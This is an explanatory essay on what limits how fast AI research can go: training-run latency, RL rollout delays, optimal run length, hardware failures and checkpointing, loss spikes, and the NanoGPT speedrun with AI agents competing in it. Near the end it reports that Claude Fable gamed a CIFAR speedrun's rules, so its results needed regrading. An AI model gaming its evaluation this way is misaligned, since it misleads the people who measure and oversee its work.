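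Part of this time depends on how much data has to move. A laboratory can add capacity by buying more chips and network links, although each chip then does less useful work. Another part comes from the minimum time needed to deliver even the smallest message or finish the smallest calculation, which more chips don't reduce. These delays add up because a model's layers have to run in order, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to calculate corrections.

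Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each step in this sequence takes at least 9 microseconds on current hardware. In their simplified model, each block of layers needs two such steps in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A model with 100 blocks therefore needs at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, for one update. At that speed, the 940,000 updates in the example would take about 56 minutes, roughly 1/1,400 of 54 days.

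Nobody could train the model that fast today, because it would take far more than 1,400 times as many chips, and most of them would be idle, waiting for data. But the estimate suggests that the physical limit on the speed of each update accounts for very little of the 54 days. In current training, a matrix multiplication on one chip typically takes one to ten milliseconds, at least a hundred times the minimum delay.

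The limit will matter more as models grow, because larger models need more text and therefore more updates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a run could be if it had to finish within three months. Above about 2 × 10^28 arithmetic operations, moving data would start to leave chips idle for much of the time. Above about 2 × 10^31, the run could not finish in three months, however many chips it used. Grok 3, the largest run in Epoch AI's list, used 3.5 × 10^26 operations and came out in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 3, runs would reach the first limit in 2027 and the second around the end of 2031.

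Both limits are very uncertain because they depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows only as the sixth root of training compute. If it grew about as the cube root, as DeepSeek's results suggest, the first limit would rise from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^33. The square-root law of Bergsma and colleagues falls in between, implying growth at roughly the fourth root of compute if the model and the text grow in proportion. Faster connections between chips would help less, raising the limits by a factor of 100 at most.

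### The second chain in reinforcement learning

Pretraining uses text that already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate the answers it learns from, one token at a time. If an answer to a hard problem is 100,000 tokens long and the model generates 50 tokens a second, the answer takes 33 minutes. If each update has to wait for new answers, 1,000 updates take 23 days, even if computing the updates takes no time.

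More chips let the model write more answers at once but do much less to speed up a single answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes writing answers as a far stronger bottleneck now that reasoning models use 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer. Training a model to write shorter answers would help, but Liu and colleagues argue that some problems need long sequences of steps that depend on earlier ones.

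An agent also has to wait for its tools. If the agent in this example stops four times to run a five-minute set of software tests, each attempt takes 53 minutes, and 1,000 updates take 37 days. Faster thinking would shorten the writing but not the 20 minutes of tests in each attempt.

In reinforcement learning, each update to the model often has to wait for the slowest answer in a batch. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large-scale systems still collect a full batch of answers from one version of the model before they update it. A few very long answers can then leave many chips idle.

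Asynchronous training removes this wait by letting some chips write answers while others update the model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the chips writing answers use a slightly old copy of the model, which takes up extra memory. In the example without tools, the laboratory could make an update every 3.3 minutes instead of every 33, so the 1,000 updates would take 2.3 days instead of 23. It would need ten times as many answers in progress at once.

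The model would change about ten times, though, in the time it took to generate an answer. It would be learning from mistakes it might no longer make, and the laboratory would still have to wait 33 minutes to see how any one update affected a complete answer. Training can also break down if the answers are too old. *COPC* (2026) reports that most of the asynchronous methods it compared collapsed late in training when the task was to search for information. Its proposed method, which corrects for the age of the answers, stayed stable even with answers 64 updates old and trained 1.7 times as fast as a synchronous method.

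Older answers are not necessarily worse. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that uses answers from models at most three versions old. The model solved 58.9 percent of problems when its answers were fresh and 55.6 percent when they were one version old. The older answers were 47 percent longer, because harder problems take longer and are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap in accuracy disappeared. This is good evidence that slightly old answers are as likely to be correct as fresh ones, but less direct evidence that a model learns as much from them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a laboratory that discards the oldest answers may therefore lose a disproportionate share of the hardest problems.

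### How long laboratories choose to train

If the physical minimum for the pretraining example is under an hour, the 54 days mostly reflect how many chips the lab has and how it chooses to use them. Past runs support this. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 95 days and xAI trained Grok 3 for 90, although Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute. The Technology Innovation Institute took 180 days to train Falcon-180B with less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Falcon's long run seems to have come from a shortage of chips, which would make much of the wait a compute bottleneck.

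A lab that already uses every chip it can spare can still give a model more compute by training for longer. Extending the run stops being worthwhile when a run started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake the current one. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates when this happens.

Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run of L years has to start L years before the deadline, with whatever chips and methods exist then. The useful compute it gets is proportional to:

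L × e^(−gL)

For a fixed end date, a longer run has more time to compute but starts with worse tools. The best length is L = 1/g, where g is the exponential rate at which the tools improve. At that length, starting a day later would improve the tools by just enough to make up for the lost day.

Using 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues calculated that the longest sensible training run would be 3.6 years if only chips improved, 1.2 years if algorithms also improved, and 6.5 months if budgets grew as well. These figures assume that the laboratory uses the same chips throughout the run. A laboratory that can add new chips partway through has less reason to wait for a bigger budget, and a calculation added in May 2026 gives a limit of 10.2 months for that case.

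A later estimate by Epoch AI leaves out growing budgets for this reason and uses newer growth rates of threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold a year for chip performance per dollar. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the longest sensible run 8.6 months, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. In Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, which shortens the result to about eight months if algorithms still improve threefold a year. Much faster algorithmic progress would shorten it a great deal, which would affect how quickly an accelerating loop could retrain its models.

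The argument applies less well to a laboratory that rents a small share of a large cloud, because the laboratory can wait until close to its deadline and then train briefly on many more chips. It would run into the critical batch size and the limits on communication sooner than a laboratory that owns its chips.

Actual runs have been much shorter than eight months. The table shows some of the best-known ones from Epoch AI's list, with two newer runs at the end. For those two, the compute is a rough estimate that assumes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token.

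| Model | Published | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 33 | about 1.3 × 10^24 |
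| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | about 21 | about 6 × 10^24 |

The 33-day figure for Trinity Large comes from Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* and covers only pretraining. Microsoft AI (2026) says MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion at a time. Microsoft's figures imply about 510 hours of pretraining on 8,192 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, runs would reach the longest sensible length around May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. But the four largest runs in the table, from GPT-4 to Grok 3, all lasted 89 to 100 days, so the growth may already have slowed. The two runs from 2026 were shorter, but both used less compute than GPT-4. The companies with the most capable models rarely publish how long they train, so outsiders can't tell whether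 their newest runs are longer or shorter.

Competition may explain why laboratories stop training runs well before eight months. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on LessWrong, tests the theory against real runs. According to a reply quoted there, which defends a limit of about a year, developers in practice mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. AI researchers who thought 50 times faster would give laboratories another reason to avoid long runs, since they could do much more with an early result. A laboratory that employed them would have good reason to shorten each run by using larger batches and more chips, even if this wasted some compute.

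## Hardware failures, loss spikes and debugging as sources of delay

More chips shorten a training run, but they also make it fail more often, because in most systems one broken chip stops all the others. If each server independently fails r times a day on average, a run on N servers fails N × r times a day. The mean time between failures is then 1/(N × r) days, so doubling the number of servers halves it.

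*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 11 months of failures on two Meta clusters. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. At that rate, a run on 16,384 GPUs, with eight GPUs to a server, would fail about 13 times a day, or every 1.8 hours, and a run on 131,072 GPUs would fail every 14 minutes. The rate on the same cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year, as driver bugs and bad network links came and went.

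### From OPT-175B to clusters of 100,000 GPUs

Meta trained OPT-175B, a model comparable to GPT-3, on 992 GPUs and published the engineers' logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic ones. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the run needs to continue. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that a smaller run, on 384 GPUs, lost only one or two GPUs a week, but that software and disk problems stopped it for five to ten hours at a time.

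Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78 percent of them to hardware and reports that automated recovery still kept the run doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time. In *HLAT* (2024), automatic recovery raised the uptime of a run on Amazon's chips from 78 percent to 99 percent.

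*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps tested spare servers ready to replace broken ones. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs had 175 incidents, including planned code changes, and spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful work. By these figures, the rate of interruptions per GPU was roughly a ninth of that in the OPT-175B run.

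Google's Gemini 2.5 training run had hardware interruptions several times an hour. *Gemini 2.5* (Google, 2025) explains that the system continued with fewer chips after a local failure, so it lost tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The chips were computing 93.4 percent of the time, but about 4.5 percent of the updates they computed were repeats or rewinds for debugging, so new progress took up about 89 percent of the run.

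The largest published case is again Meta's. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of ten minutes, which left only 44 percent of the time for training. Their solution restarts only the group of servers where the failure occurred, while the other groups keep training. This cuts the recovery time to three minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

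| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 4 to 7 days | |
| OPT-175B | 992 | about 14 hours | |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | about 12 hours | up to 97% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | under an hour | 93% |
| Meta's largest cluster | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with partial restarts |

With a useful share of 93 percent, a run that needs 54 days of computing takes about four days longer. With 44 percent, it takes more than twice as long. When the useful share is that low, adding chips can slow a run down. If recovery always takes ten minutes and the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, total progress peaks when failures come every 20 minutes, which on Meta's figures happens at about 90,000 GPUs. If recovery takes three minutes, the peak is at about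 300,000. Recovery takes longer on larger clusters, so the real peaks would be at somewhat lower GPU counts.

### How often to save a run

After a failure, the run has to repeat everything since its last checkpoint. Frequent saving reduces the repeated work, but each save may pause the run. If a save takes time δ and happens once every interval T, it uses a share δ/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. If the mean time between failures is M, the repeated work takes up a share T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

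T = √(2 × δ × M)

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) credits a 1974 paper by Young with the rule that the best interval between saves is √(2δM), where δ is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. With one-minute saves and a failure every three hours, that is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take about 5 percent of the time, or about 10 percent together, not counting the time to reload after each failure. The minimum share of time lost to saving and repeated work is √(2δ/M), so a cluster four times as large loses twice the share of its time if it fails four times as often.

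Shortening the pause for each save from one minute to one second would let the run save every two and a half minutes and lose only 1.4 percent of its time. ByteDance's system saves after every update with less than 0.9 percent overhead, by copying the checkpoint to the memory of other servers while the chips keep computing.

Operators don't always save checkpoints at the best interval. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs where a run failed about every 56 hours and saving a checkpoint took 18 seconds. The best interval was 45 minutes, but the operators saved every 134 minutes for most of the run, so they lost 2.2 percent of the time instead of about 1.3 percent. Each failure wiped out about an hour of training on average, and reloading then took a median of 31 minutes.

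### Hardware errors that raise no alarm

A chip can also give a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. The chips combine their results at every update, so one wrong number can spread to the whole model. The loss may then jump, or the run may stop because a calculation no longer gives a valid number. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the parameters can drift from their correct values while the loss looks much the same.

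Hardware faults that cause silent data corruption are rare but slow to find. On a 32,000-GPU run at Meta, silent corruption and related numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind one of these errors, and reports that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70 percent of these faults.

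When other tests fail, ByteDance's system looks for the faulty server by running a cut-down version of the training job on many small groups of servers at once. Suppose one of 24 servers is faulty. The system first divides them into six groups of four and finds the group that fails. It then forms six new groups, none containing two servers from the same old group, and repeats the test. The faulty server is the only one in both failing groups. This takes two rounds, while testing the servers one at a time could take 24.

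Google avoids most of the search for faulty chips by immediately repeating any suspicious update and comparing the intermediate results from each chip. This works because the same calculation should give exactly the same answer twice. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the system repeated about 0.25 percent of updates, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed a real hardware error. It identified faulty chips within a few minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs.

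### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a model's error during training. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few updates and do little harm, from wide ones, which can leave a model performing close to random guessing.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a two-parameter model to explain a loss spike. Training is like moving a ball towards the bottom of a valley in steps whose length depends on the learning rate. Where the sides are steep, each step overshoots and lands higher on the other side, so the error grows. The bouncing also carries the ball along the valley until it reaches a part with gentler sides, where it settles. Nobody knows whether spikes in large models have the same cause.

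Engineers usually respond to a loss spike by restarting the run from an earlier checkpoint. Google's 2022 PaLM run had about 20 spikes. According to *COPUS* (2026), the engineers restarted from about 100 updates before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes skipping a billion tokens. For OPT-175B, Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

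Skipping the batches that trigger a loss spike may not remove its cause. In tests on a small model, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping them only delayed the instability, which seemed to come from the model's parameters and the optimizer's running averages.

Researchers have also found ways to make spikes rarer. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) lists several, including choosing better starting values for the parameters, rescaling the numbers that represent each token, and making smaller updates to those numbers. Meta used smaller batches early in the Llama 3 run to make it more stable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports few spikes, none of which required engineers to step in.

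Spikes still occur, though. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models, four of which trained stably. The largest has 375 billion parameters, and the team rewound its training 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The team suspects that spikes continued late into training because the learning rate stayed at its peak. In the smallest model, whose learning rate fell during the run, 91 percent of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training.

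In one episode, loss spikes repeatedly held up the training of the largest model. Near update 199,555, its loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from update 199,500 several times and spiked again at nearly the same place each time. It got past that point only after a rewind to update 196,000. New spikes then appeared near update 200,520, and the run restarted from update 200,500 more than forty times before a rewind to 200,000 worked. The team had set no limit on the automatic monitor's restarts because it wanted engineers to notice the repeats and decide how far to rewind. A faster engineer could have stepped in after the second or third failure, but would still have had to wait for the run to pass that point again to know whether the rewind had gone far enough.

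### Debugging as a chain of attempts

Many bugs force researchers to wait in the same way. Suppose a fault appears only after two days of a run. An engineer spends 12 hours finding a likely cause and writing a fix, then waits two days to see whether the fault returns. If the fifth fix works, debugging takes 12.5 days. An engineer who thought 50 times faster would need about 14 minutes for each fix, but debugging would still take just over ten days.

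If someone finds a way to reproduce the fault in an hour, the ordinary engineer finishes in 2.7 days and the fast one in about six hours. Faster thinking then gives a speedup of about 10, compared with only 1.2 when the fault takes two days to recur. A fast researcher therefore has good reason to put a lot of effort into finding a quicker test before trying any fix.

One quick test is to restart from a checkpoint just before the fault, as the K2 team did. Another is to use a smaller model or fewer machines, but some faults appear only at full size. On Lablup's cluster, loading the data for a run on 60 servers took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, although the problem had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. Specialists from several companies compared their logs and found that the servers were all reading small, scattered pieces of data at once and overwhelming the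 storage system. Their changes cut the start-up time to less than eight minutes. Faster researchers could have analyzed the logs sooner, but they would still have needed all 60 servers to see the problem.

A laboratory can also restart a run before it knows why the run failed. When a ByteDance run froze during an evaluation, the system replaced a group of six servers with spares and resumed training. Background tests took several days to show that two of the six had defective chips. The diagnosis took as long as before, but training no longer had to wait for it.

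An automated system can try the simplest remedies first. Across 19 large ByteDance runs, removing a suspect server as soon as a check flagged it resolved 33 percent of failures, restarting alone resolved 23 percent, and undoing a recent code change resolved 9 percent. Only about 1 percent needed the group-by-group search.

Automatic recovery also avoids waiting for people. On Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic restarts worked and 3.3 hours when people had to step in. Some manual recoveries took up to 53 hours because the failures came at night or on weekends. But only 4 of the 12 series of automatic restarts succeeded, and one series failed 30 times in a row because nobody had fixed the underlying problem. An AI agent watching the run could recognise a repeated failure and try something else. OpenAI's agents already succeed at about four in five of the run-monitoring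 tasks they receive.

| Delay | Example | What faster thinking can do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | seconds with ByteDance's checks, many minutes without | little beyond what automatic checks do |
| Finding the cause | over an hour and a half for one frozen ByteDance run | shortens the reasoning, but not the tests |
| Writing a fix | 12 hours, with diagnosis, in the example above | removes nearly all of it |
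| Reloading and restarting | 10 minutes at Meta, 31 at Lablup | only helps design a faster system |
| Repeating lost updates | half the time between saves, on average | only helps design a faster system |
| Waiting for a fault to recur | two days in the example above | only helps find a quicker test |

On well-run clusters, these delays together add roughly a tenth or less to the length of a large run. That estimate excludes debugging before launch, when faults like Lablup's eight-hour start-up are most likely to appear. Laboratories rarely publish how long this debugging takes.

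## Making each experiment shorter

Researchers can also redesign an experiment to get its result sooner. The best-documented case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The starting code, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes in May 2024. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated research system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds in June 2026. The new record is about 35 times as fast as the starting code.

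### Where the speedup came from

Contestants changed almost every part of the training. The examples below come from the early records listed in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). Kernels are the low-level programs that run on the chips.

| Kind of change | Example | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Muon, a new rule for updating the parameters | 31.4 | 24.9 |
| Architecture | several changes to the layers and their starting values | 22.3 | 15.2 |
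| Division of work | sharing Muon's extra arithmetic among the chips | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| Number formats | 16-bit numbers for intermediate results | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Kernels | new attention software, used on much longer stretches of text | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Data handling | smaller batches | 2.99 | 2.93 |

The clock covers only training, not compilation, which turns the code into programs for the chips, or a warm-up on dummy data. In early 2025 the first compilation took about five minutes, longer than the three-minute run that followed. Jordan banned a compiler setting that added about 25 minutes of preparation to save three seconds of timed training. A researcher who keeps changing the code may therefore wait much longer than the record time for each result.

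Recompiling in the middle of a run does count toward its time. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students at Yale tried training on short passages first and lengthening them in stages. They expected to save about three seconds, but the software had to recompile at every stage, which took more time than the shorter passages saved.

Most of the speedup came from needing fewer updates. The original run used 10 billion tokens at about half a million per update, or about 19,000 updates of 0.14 seconds each. The students' own record, set in May 2026, took 81.2 seconds for about 1,450 updates, or 0.056 seconds each. The number of updates had fallen 13-fold and the time per update 2.5-fold, but only the reduction in updates shortened the chain of dependent steps.

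Changes that reduce the number of updates can also make each update slower. On the students' development machine, cutting 30 updates saved 1.64 seconds, but the model then missed the required loss. The students added a small correction to the attention layers, which let the model reach that loss without the 30 updates. The correction slowed each update, adding 1.09 seconds in total, so the record improved by only about half a second.

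In principle, the run could be much shorter than 77.5 seconds. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified estimate, a 12-layer model needs at least 0.43 milliseconds per update, so 1,450 updates would take at least 0.6 seconds.

Progress has slowed, though. In eight months the record fell from 45 minutes to three, then stayed near three minutes until July 2025 (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*). From early 2025 to June 2026 it fell 2.3-fold, or about 1.8-fold a year. The early entrants were mostly catching up with published research. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026 and attributed a 6.7-fold speedup to methods taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0-fold to adaptations of existing methods, and 1.6-fold to inventions.

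A similar contest for models that work on tables of data has cut training time from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, according to *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*. The organisers started the contest because slow training was holding up their research. An experiment that nobody has tried to shorten may therefore contain a lot of waste, but a laboratory that has already tuned its standard tests shouldn't expect another 35-fold speedup.

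### How well AI agents do at the speedrun

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used the first 21 records to test whether AI agents could repeat known discoveries. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next. Some agents had no hint. Others had a description of the change as an outline of the program, as plain text, as a short paper, or as a combination of these. The score is the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovered:

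(old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

Muon, for example, cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. An agent that started from the older code and reached 28.8 minutes would score 40 percent.

Without hints, none of the four models, all from late 2024 or early 2025, recovered more than 20 percent of the speedup on average. With hints, the best result was about 46 percent, by OpenAI's o3-mini when given all three descriptions. Zhao and colleagues also had the same agent start each improvement from its own previous code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. An agent that works through a series of discoveries faster than people do gains little if its mistakes accumulate in this way.

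Agents in 2026 are much better, and some find improvements that people had not found. Results depend heavily on the model and the setup. In a July experiment, METR (2026) gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on record 78. Repeated checks showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while the gains from two older models were indistinguishable from noise.

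Another version of the contest counts updates instead of seconds, so it comes closer to measuring serial depth. In May, after about 10,000 runs, agents run by the company Prime Intellect needed 2,930 updates, beating the human record of 2,990, but the company found that they depended on human records for new ideas. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, tested 18 models without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 updates. By then the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 in a day and 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap between the baseline and the human record. No model invented a fundamentally new method.

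The August runs also show that experiments can depend on one another even when each takes only minutes. The best agents returned to ideas that had failed, because a setting that did nothing under the old recipe might help under a new one. Claude Opus 5 set one of its records this way. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced an earlier record, once another change had made them useless. Testing every idea in parallel against the original recipe would have missed both changes.

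Where runs are this short, researchers seem to spend more time thinking than waiting. Based on interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimates that each 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work. Most of that work goes into ideas that fail. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Researchers who thought 50 times faster would probably gain far more here than in work that depends on week-long runs.

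In extreme cases, checking a result takes longer than running the experiment. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable cut the record time for a small image-recognition task from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds. It also exploited gaps in the rules, so people had to do a lot of regrading to find out how much of the speedup was real.

### Small models and scaling laws

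Most laboratories don't need a model to reach a fixed loss quickly. They want to know whether a change would improve a much larger model. The usual method is to train small models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the size they care about. Such a curve is called a scaling law. A common form is:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

C is the compute used for training, the floor is the loss that no amount of compute could remove, and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. A method with a smaller a looks better in small runs, but a larger b matters more as the runs grow.

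Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method has a = 1 and b = 0.05, and a new one has a = 0.97 and b = 0.045. Compute is measured in units of the smallest run.

| Compute | Old method's loss above the floor | New method's loss above the floor | Advantage of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.641 | −1.6% |

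A researcher who tested only at the smallest size would adopt the new method and make the large model worse. Someone who tested at the first three sizes could see the advantage shrinking and predict that it would reverse at about 440 units. For each method, those tests use about 1 percent of the compute of the largest run, and the researcher can run them all at the same time.

But the prediction relies on small differences, and training is noisy. In the speedrun, the final loss varies by about 0.0014 between runs of identical code, which is more than the improvement behind many records. The Yale students tried each idea once and then repeated the promising ones at least eight times. The repeats don't depend on one another, so with enough chips they take no longer than a single run.

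A method can also fail in a large model only because researchers used the learning rate that suited a small one, since the best learning rate usually changes with a model's size. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed how to rescale a network so that the best settings stay roughly the same as its size changes. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the large run. This is strong evidence that small experiments can find good settings for a large model of a known design, but it doesn't show whether they can predict if a new design will work.

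Even a good scaling law can't measure something that small models don't do, such as solving the hard programming tasks used in reinforcement learning. A laboratory can make the tasks easier, but then has to assume that what helps on easy tasks also helps on hard ones.

### Stopping early and starting from a checkpoint

Researchers often stop a run early if it looks poor. Suppose a full test takes ten days, one idea in ten works, and a failure is obvious after one day. If researchers test ideas one at a time and run every test to the end, finding a success takes 100 days on average. Early stopping cuts the average to 19 days, with nine spent on failures and ten on the idea that works. The successful run still takes ten days, so early stopping helps most when many ideas fail.

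An early result can also be misleading. The learning rate usually falls gradually at the end of training, and much of the improvement comes then. A run with a high learning rate may look worse for most of training and still finish ahead. According to djdumpling, whether a model reaches the target in the speedrun depends almost entirely on the last 200 of about 1,450 updates. Prime Intellect tightened its rules partly because agents in earlier experiments had stopped runs much too soon.

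Short tests disadvantage methods that take time to start working. The Yale students tried four optimizers that keep slow-moving averages of past updates or similar records, and none improved on the speedrun's code. One of them averages over tens of thousands of updates, so it could hardly have shown a benefit in a run of 1,450. It might still help in a large run with hundreds of thousands of updates.

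Starting from a checkpoint avoids repeating the early part of training. To judge new data for Llama 3, Meta took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the new source, while lowering the learning rate to zero. The full run used about 15 trillion tokens, so each test used less than 1 percent as many. Research on reinforcement learning benefits in the same way, because it normally starts from a pretrained model.

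This works less well for changes that affect a model from the beginning, such as a new architecture or different starting values. It can also favour options that resemble the original training, because the old optimizer and data have shaped the parameters. Data that helps near the end of a run may not help at the start, so Meta's researchers would have needed a different test to learn which text to use first.

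### What carries over to large models

The speedrun has produced at least one method that works at a much larger scale. Keller Jordan and others introduced the method, Muon, there in October 2024, reporting that it needed about a third less text and added less than 2 percent to the running time. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, which it had trained with a version of Muon. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. METR notes that GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, also used Muon.

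Moonshot's researchers had to change Muon as they scaled it up. They first adjusted the size of its updates and added a term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. In bigger runs, some numbers inside the attention layers grew until training became unstable, so the researchers capped those numbers. Nobody could have discovered this problem in a three-minute run, because it doesn't occur there.

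Researchers also disagree about how much Muon helps. Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half the compute of AdamW, the usual optimizer. In a 2025 comparison, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned each optimizer carefully and found a smaller advantage, which shrank as models got larger. Methods of Muon's type were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Wen's team attributed some of the larger reported gains to poorly tuned versions of AdamW. The speedrun showed that Muon was useful, but its result was a poor guide to how much Muon would help elsewhere.

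The other evidence also suggests partial transfer. In October 2024 Jordan scaled the speedrun's code up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The code was 2.5 times cheaper at this size, while on the small model it was at the time about 3.5 times as fast as the original. Some of this difference may come from the two comparisons using different measures of quality. Jordan agrees that some of the speedrun's methods are unlikely to scale.

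Karpathy later used many of the speedrun's improvements in a separate project. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he reported that training a model to match the largest GPT-2 took 3.04 hours on eight H100s. OpenAI had needed 168 hours on 32 older chips in 2019. Better chips account for part of this 55-fold reduction in training time. Karpathy also let an agent search for improvements on a small model. Kahn (2026) reports that 20 of the agent's changes, applied together to a larger model, cut its training time by 11 percent. The larger model was still tiny compared with those at leading laboratories.

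Agents may find changes that transfer to other models less well than the changes people find. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the ideas in METR's experiment good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. An agent rewarded only for reaching a loss of 3.28 sooner has no incentive to prefer a general method to one that fits this target. A laboratory could correct for this by scoring agents on models of several sizes, but the tests would take longer.

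### Whether laboratories would take the savings as time

The speedrun supports the case for an intelligence explosion because software alone made a serial step that looked fixed 35 times shorter. Forethought's argument that training runs could get shorter as algorithms improve relies on the same effect. If AI researchers could shorten every useful experiment this much, it would be a long time before waiting for results slowed them down much.

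Sceptics can point out that laboratories have usually used such savings to run bigger experiments, much as Gustafson found that people use bigger computers for bigger problems. Grok 3, for example, took about as long to train as GPT-4 had two years earlier, despite better algorithms and far more compute. The speedrun is different because its rules fix the target, so contestants can use an improvement only to shorten the run.

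The sceptics are right about what laboratories have done, but the laboratories chose to do it, and much faster researchers would have good reason to choose differently. Shorter tests would be useful only if they remained informative, which depends on what the test model has to match. If it only has to reach a fixed level of ability, every improvement in training shortens the test. If it has to use a fixed fraction of the full run's compute, say a thousandth, better algorithms will make the test model more capable, but the test will take just as long on the same chips. Muon is, up to a point, an example of the first case, and the instability that Moonshot found is closer to the second.

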